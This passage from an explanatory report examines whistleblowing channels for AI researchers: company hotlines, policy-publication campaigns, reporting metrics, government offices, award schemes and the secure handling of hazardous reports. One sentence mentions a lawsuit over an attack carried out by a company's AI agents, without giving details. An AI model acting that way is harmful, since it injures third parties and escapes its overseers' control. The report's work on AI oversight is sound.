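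OpenAI may also contact people 30 to 45 days after it closes certain investigations, such as those into harassment or retaliation, to ask whether they have suffered reprisals. That is too early to detect a bad annual review or a smaller equity grant. Further checks after six and 12 months would catch more, and the checks should also follow investigations into safety concerns.

AIWI reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first raised their concerns internally. This figure doesn't measure how likely internal reporting is to lead to retaliation. Most people start inside the company, including 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021, so most victims of retaliation would have started there even if all routes were equally risky. Comparing the 95 and 75 per cent figures can't show how much extra risk internal reporting carries,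 because they cover different groups.

Policies should also state what staff may tell outside evaluators. OpenAI's policy protects reports to public authorities but lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to an article by Koch and two co-authors. OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information.

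### Keeping dangerous details out of the report

A report may contain instructions for stealing model weights or getting past a model's safeguards. A hotline that stores full reports becomes a valuable target for thieves, and its outside supplier may not be equipped to protect such material.

Splitting a report in two is safer. The hotline receives a short description of the problem, its seriousness and the location of the evidence. The technical details stay in the company's restricted systems, where an investigator with the right clearance can retrieve them.

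This also protects the reporter, who doesn't have to copy files or create a new log entry by reopening them. The company should give directors a summary by default and let them see the details, under the same security rules, if they need them to make a decision.

### Pressure on companies to publish

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in Washington in July 2025, with support from more than 30 organisations and individuals. AIWI lists Transparency International, the National Whistleblower Center and the AI scientist Stuart Russell among them. The campaign grades companies only on openness. At level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At level 1, it publishes the policy, and at level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them.

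AIWI argues that publishing a policy doesn't put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because complaint procedures aren't trade secrets. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Some AI companies were less welcoming, and one, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

In January 2026, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind had told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public, but it cited Google's general code of conduct. It added that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. No AI company had reached level 2. Anthropic had promised to monitor its system but had not committed to publishing the results.

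The campaign's effect is hard to judge. AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but both that policy and OpenAI's revision appeared within weeks of SB 53 taking effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI also told AIWI that it had been rewriting its policy before it received AIWI's criticisms.

The Future of Life Institute, which supports the campaign, has its own assessment. Its November 2025 questionnaire asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing, including who oversees the system, whom it protects and whether contracts restrict safety disclosures. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), independent reviewers grade companies in several areas. The 2025 editions counted whistleblowing towards "governance and accountability", along with company structure. The Future of Life Institute published these grades in July 2026:

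| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The governance grade combines four indicators, so it is only a rough guide to a company's reporting channel. The questionnaire also relies on what companies choose to report. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that staff could report to a board member or committee. Its published policy at the time named managers, HR, lawyers and the hotline as recipients, and mentioned the board only to say that the company might refer certain cases to it. A researcher choosing an employer should read the policy as well as the grade.

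### How to judge whether a channel works

Six measures give a reasonable picture if a company tracks them together over several years.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Reports in a year, divided by average headcount, times 100 | A low figure can mean few problems or widespread fear |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports as a share of all reports | A fall can mean more trust, or that frightened people have stopped reporting |
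| Time to reply | Median and longest time until a person gives a substantive answer | Automatic receipts make the company look faster |
| Share substantiated | Closed reports that investigators confirmed, fully or partly | A high share can mean that staff wait until they have proof |
| Retaliation complaints | Complaints per 100 reporters, plus the share who left within a year compared with similar colleagues | People who fear retaliation may not complain about it |
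| Staff trust | Share who tell an anonymous survey that they would use the channel | Staff who trust the company least may skip the survey |

The number of reports depends on how many problems staff notice and what share of them they report. For example, staff at a company of 1,000 might notice 10 serious problems in a year and report 80 per cent of them. At another company of the same size, staff might notice 80 and report 10 per cent. Both companies would receive eight reports, or 0.8 per 100 staff, but the first would have two unreported problems and the second would have 72.

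An outside audit can help estimate how often staff report the problems they know about. If auditors find 20 problems that staff knew about, and staff had already reported five of them, the reporting rate is about 25 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 47 per cent, but even at the upper end, staff would have kept quiet about most of the problems they knew about. The estimate assumes that staff are equally likely to report the problems auditors find and the ones they miss.

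More reports can be a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer serious lawsuits. Better-run companies may both receive more reports and break fewer rules, so the study doesn't prove that reporting prevented the fines, but it does make it hard to treat a low number of reports as a good sign.

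A small company that receives only a few reports a year could publish combined figures for several years, so that nobody can work out the result of a particular case.

### Leaks, weak complaints and slow decisions

Executives fear that whistleblowing systems will give staff an excuse to release trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose such secrets. But an internal report stays inside the company, and a researcher who gets a proper answer there has less reason to go elsewhere. The objection is stronger when reports go to an outside ombudsman.

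AI companies already face a similar problem as they let independent evaluators work inside their offices. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. One proposed solution is to bar evaluators from working at two AI companies at once, which would suit an ombudsman too. Another is to have company employees watch the evaluators work, but this would defeat the purpose of a reporting channel because a worried researcher could not speak to the ombudsman in private.

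A company can close most weak safety reports quickly. If it receives 30 in a year and each takes three hours to close, the total is 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks for one person. The company can discipline someone who knowingly makes a false report, but it should not punish honest mistakes, because that would teach other staff to wait until they are certain, and by then the model may have been released.

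Managers may also worry that anyone who dislikes a release could stop it by filing a report, so most reports should not delay a release. The company could allow a short pause, perhaps of three days, only if a second technical reviewer agrees that the report describes a plausible and severe danger that would be hard to reverse after release. Before the pause ended, a named executive or board committee would have to decide whether to proceed and record the reasons. The company could still go ahead, but the people responsible could not later claim that they hadn't been told.

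## Designing a government reporting office for AI

A company's employees or board members have the final say on warnings raised through its internal reporting channel. If they decide to release a model despite a researcher's warning, she needs someone outside the company who can overrule them. A public office can accept a complaint about a chief executive without involving him, order the company to hand over test logs, and seek a fine or a court order.

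Few offices combine legal powers with technical knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute employs people who could understand a report about a dangerous model, but it has no statutory power to demand a company's documents. A state attorney general can demand the documents but may lack staff who can interpret them.

### What 30 earlier cases suggest

Most whistleblowers eventually report outside their organisation, according to Beri and Baker, who studied 30 cases to help governments design a reporting office for AI. They drew the cases, which date from 1978 to 2020, at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. For each case, they typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on interviews, news reports and academic work, then filled in 58 fields about the person,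 the wrongdoing, the report and its consequences.

They left fields blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges. For instance, 17 of the 30 certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Made their first report outside it | 50% |
| Made their last report outside it | At least 83% |
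| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their careers | 43–57% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation beforehand | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |

These percentages don't measure the risk to an AI researcher. Famous cases probably include too many people who suffered, because a dismissal makes a better news story than a quiet correction, and too few who stayed anonymous. The sample also leaves out people whose reports failed or who kept quiet. Even if the lists were representative, a sample of 30 would put the true retaliation rate between about 39 and 73 per cent, counting only the certain cases.

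Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office and the laws behind it:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any sanction.
2. Set sanctions high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
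6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider adding a body that advises people before they report.

The cases best support the recommendations on retaliation and staffing, because many people feared punishment or doubted that anyone would act. They provide little evidence about financial rewards, since only four of the 30 used a process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker base that recommendation mainly on economic theory, a review of experiments and the SEC's record. They focus on attracting reports and leave open how an office should investigate them, which may be the harder problem for AI.

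### What four existing offices can act on

A law can protect a report even if the office that receives it has no power to fix the problem.

| Office | What it can act on | Technical help | Example of a report it probably could not act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act | Its own specialists and a panel of independent scientists | Danger from a model that a company uses only outside the EU |
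| New York Attorney General | Fraud, hacking and poor data security; the RAISE Act from January 2027 | A new AI unit, still recruiting in late November 2026 | A dangerous release that breaks no law |
| California Attorney General | Breaches of SB 53 and of consumer protection law | Possibly independent auditors, under a system the state is developing | The same |
| SEC | Breaches of securities law | A unit for fraud involving new technology | A danger that the company has described honestly to investors |

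The EU AI Office's online tool is open to people with a professional connection to a company the Office supervises. According to the European Commission, they can attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. Members of the public have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. This division is sensible because it keeps complaints from the public out of the queue for insiders.

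The Office also has the strongest powers of the four. It is part of the Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model. However, its description of the whistleblower tool doesn't give the number of reports received or of staff who read them.

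New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers on 17 September 2026 to report dangerous or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. The alert named no company, and workers can report anonymously, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Two months later she announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and give technical help to the rest of her office. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that its head, Cristy Phillips, had been special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The office was advertising for attorneys for the unit, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Attorneys investigating a report would need engineers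 to tell them whether a model's safeguards work.

New York will have such people at a new state research centre at Binghamton University, which will involve more than 80 scientists. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, however, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The attorney general could subpoena test logs and let a few of the centre's scientists read them under strict confidentiality rules.

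A third body, an office within the state's financial regulator, registers large developers and will oversee their incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If an employee believes her company has hidden an incident, that office can check whether the company filed a report, and the attorney general can sue. The two should share one intake form so that employees don't have to work out which office handles what.

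New York's laws don't fully cover the three example concerns described earlier. The attorney general could treat an omitted evaluation as a deceptive practice if it made a safety report misleading. Unguarded model weights would be harder to act on, because the SHIELD Act, the data security law her office cites, protects personal information. The RAISE Act may help from January if the company has published security commitments that it doesn't keep. If a researcher reports a danger that breaks no law, section 740 may protect the researcher's job, but the attorney general would have no violation to pursue. The attorney general's new unit also develops policy proposals, so it could use the report to argue for a new law, but that law would come too late for next week's release.

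California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack after outside investigators had published detailed accounts of what the company's agents did. To judge an employee's warning about an unreleased model, the state would have to do more of the technical work itself. StateScoop reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models, and those auditors might be able to help with that work.

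From 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised, combined information each year about the reports covered employees have made. A bill before the New York City Council would require similar reporting on AI whistleblower complaints to the city.

The SEC publishes much more. It received about 26,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and paid 65 whistleblowers, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). That is about one person paid for every 400 tips, but cases take years, so most of the 65 probably reported much earlier. The SEC created a unit for fraud involving emerging technologies in February 2025, but its overall enforcement has fallen. It filed 235 stand-alone cases in fiscal 2026, down from 501 in 2023. Fewer than 7 per cent of the 2026 cases, or at most 16 across all industries, were against public companies or their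 subsidiaries.

### How many specialists an AI office would need

Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips. At 26,000 tips a year, each person would handle between 520 and 870.

An office that took reports only from AI insiders would need fewer people but more expertise. Karl Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide can see the most serious problems. As a rough calculation, if there are 3,000 of them and one in 100 files a report each year, the office would receive 30 serious reports annually. If each report takes two technical specialists three weeks, the total is 180 weeks of work, or about four full-time jobs. Doubling both the number of reports and the time each one takes would raise that to 16.

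Recruiting even four specialists could be difficult, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. Those who hope to return to the industry may also hesitate to anger a future employer. The office could borrow university scientists for single cases and require them to declare any shares or job offers. It would still need at least one permanent expert on call, because arranging a contract with a university could take too long when a report concerns a release planned for the next day.

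### Awards as a share of fines

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC must pay eligible whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The information must be original and provided voluntarily, as the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains.

| Fiscal year | Tips received | People paid | Total awards |
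|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 25,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | 65 | $158 million |

SEC whistleblower awards in 2026 averaged about $2.4 million per person, but that figure is misleading. One award in April exceeded $50 million, nearly a third of the year's total, while a March order awarded three people about $570,000, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026).

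SB 53 offers whistleblowers no award. If California added one and copied the SEC's percentages, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 on the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The top of that range is less than a fifth of the value of the OpenAI equity Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose, which was $1.7 million to $2 million. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, a single violation would bring no award, because the sanction has to exceed $1 million.

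An award is also uncertain. Take a researcher with $2 million in unvested equity who sees a one-in-four chance that reporting will cost her the equity, and a one-in-four chance that it will lead to a $1 million penalty. Her expected loss is $500,000, while her expected award, at 30 per cent of the penalty, is $75,000. The penalty would have to be about $6.7 million for her expected award to equal her expected loss. She might recover some of the loss through a retaliation claim, but that could take years.

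Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30 per cent of the fine unless fines are large enough to make up for a smaller share. They would keep the award below the full fine so that an employee and her company could not profit by breaking the law on purpose, paying the fine and splitting the award. With penalties as low as California's, no percentage is enough. Even if the state gave her the entire $1 million, she would recover only half of a $2 million stake.

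The proposals in New York City have the same weakness. One bill would give people 25 per cent of any money the city recovers because of their complaints, and a related bill sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. If the award applied to those penalties, a whistleblower would get at most $6,250 per violation. The bills had not become law by early October 2026.

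EU fines are large enough to fund substantial rewards for whistleblowers. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe $600 million for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and a 10 per cent reward would be $60 million. But neither the Act nor the Whistleblower Directive gives the person who reported the breach a share of the fine.

Percentage awards can also encourage people to delay reporting. A fraud that continues for another year usually leads to a larger fine, and therefore a larger award. The SEC can reduce an award if someone delayed unreasonably. An AI office would need a stricter rule, because a delay could allow a dangerous release.

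### Awards that don't depend on a fine

A timely report might persuade a company to fix a model before release, so that it never breaks the law or pays a fine. A scheme that pays only a share of fines would give the whistleblower nothing for achieving the best possible result.

A government could pay a fixed sum for information that leads to a serious correction. Britain's competition regulator offers discretionary rewards of up to £250,000 for information about cartels. An independent panel could decide whether the danger was real and whether the report made a difference. Both would be hard to judge, particularly if the company delayed a release but insisted that it had planned to do so anyway.

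Alternatively, the office could compensate whistleblowers for their losses. A commentary published by Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, argues that people will stay silent unless they have a way to recover their losses. A public fund could pay a dismissed researcher's salary and the value of her lost equity while her retaliation case continued, then reclaim the money from the company if she won. This would deter weak claims better than a prize would, because nobody could profit from it. It could be expensive, though. Supporting five people a year with $2 million each at stake would tie up $10 million, and the fund would not recover what it paid to those who lost their cases. Shares in an unlisted company are also hard to value.

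The fund should cap payments, perhaps at $1 million per person, and pay only after a quick independent review finds that the claim has reasonable grounds. That cap would cover most of what a junior researcher stands to lose, but not what a wealthy founder does.

### Whether awards attract weak claims

The SEC receives many useless tips, but its total is a poor measure of how many people submit tips. Two people submitted about 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*. They had submitted about 7,000 the year before. Everyone else submitted about 11,000 each year, so the two account for essentially all of the increase.

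An office can deal with that problem with little effort by grouping submissions from the same person. Plausible but mistaken reports are harder to screen out because someone has to investigate them. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers attribute a surge of tips to AI. Weak complaints may become longer and more convincing if people use language models to write them. The SEC's total number of tips fell slightly in fiscal 2026, so any surge does not yet appear in its annual figures.

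Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If an office regularly fined innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law, since they might be fined even if they obeyed it. A false report that the office rejects takes up only staff time at the office, but the company may have to answer questions and preserve documents, which can be a real burden for a small developer.

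Paying people only when their reports produce results limits the reward for a weak claim. The SEC denied awards to 275 claimants in fiscal 2025, more than five times as many as it paid. An AI office could add a short technical form for people to state which model their report concerns, what happened, when, and where the evidence is. Someone with real knowledge could complete it in 20 minutes, but someone guessing from news reports would struggle.

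Another objection is that money could weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker say the experimental evidence on this is conflicting. In their sample, financial motives nearly always accompanied others, and money may have been the sole motive in only one case.

Awards can also lead employees to bypass the company when they report a problem. A US Justice Department pilot scheme pays people a share of forfeited money for information the department doesn't already have. Debevoise warns employers that this encourages staff to go to prosecutors first. The scheme partly offsets this by offering leniency to companies that report themselves within 120 days of an internal complaint. An AI office could similarly let an employee keep her priority for an award if she tells the company first, but 120 days would be too long for a model about to go on sale.

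### Confidential advice before reporting

Many researchers will need advice before they are ready to report. They may not know whether a test result suggests a violation, or whether they can describe it without breaking an NDA. They may also be under great strain. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

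The proposed advice body would tell people whether they had reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken the law. A favourable written opinion could later help a researcher show that her belief was reasonable, but an unfavourable one could hurt her if the company obtained it. The law should therefore keep all these opinions confidential unless she chooses to use them.

The advisers should not work for the investigators. A researcher who only wants to ask a question may stay away if she thinks her call will automatically start an investigation. The Netherlands separates the two jobs within its national whistleblowing agency, the House for Whistleblowers. The advisers would need an exception to this separation for an immediate threat to life, and they should explain it at the start of the first conversation.

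They would also need the legal status of a government recipient. Otherwise a researcher who gave them confidential details could face the same problem as one who confides in a private evaluator.

### Classified and hazardous information

A researcher should never upload classified information to a public portal, even an encrypted one, because sending it to officials without clearance can be a crime. State attorneys general and the EU AI Office can't normally receive classified US information. The usual recipients are the inspector general of the agency concerned and, under set procedures, the congressional intelligence committees.

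AI staff may not know when information is classified. US law can treat information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if the government did not create it, so a model's answers in a safety test could count as secret even at a company with no defence contracts. A reporting portal should warn people of this risk before they type anything. It should ask only for the company, the general type of danger and a safe way to reply, then refer the person to an official with the right clearance. Congress would have to ensure that this first contact counted as a protected disclosure.

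Much of the most dangerous material is not classified. Instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, or for copying a company's model weights, could do great harm if they leaked from a government server. A public office would also hold reports about several companies, which would make it a more attractive target than any one company's hotline. CADE's *EU Commission launches confidential whistle-blower tool for reporting AI Act violations* notes that the EU tool uses certified encryption. Encryption protects a report on its way to the office, but it doesn't protect the report from an official who mishandles it or an intruder who takes over that official's computer.

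The safest approach is for the office to collect less. It could order the company to preserve its logs, and the order should cover many tests to protect the reporter. The office could then send two specialists to read the logs on the company's secure systems and bring back their conclusions without the instructions. If the specialists suspected that managers had altered the logs, they would need the power to take a sealed copy and store it offline.

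Public records laws create another risk, because a journalist or competitor could request the reports. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Any other state should make sure its own law has a similar exemption before opening a portal for AI workers.
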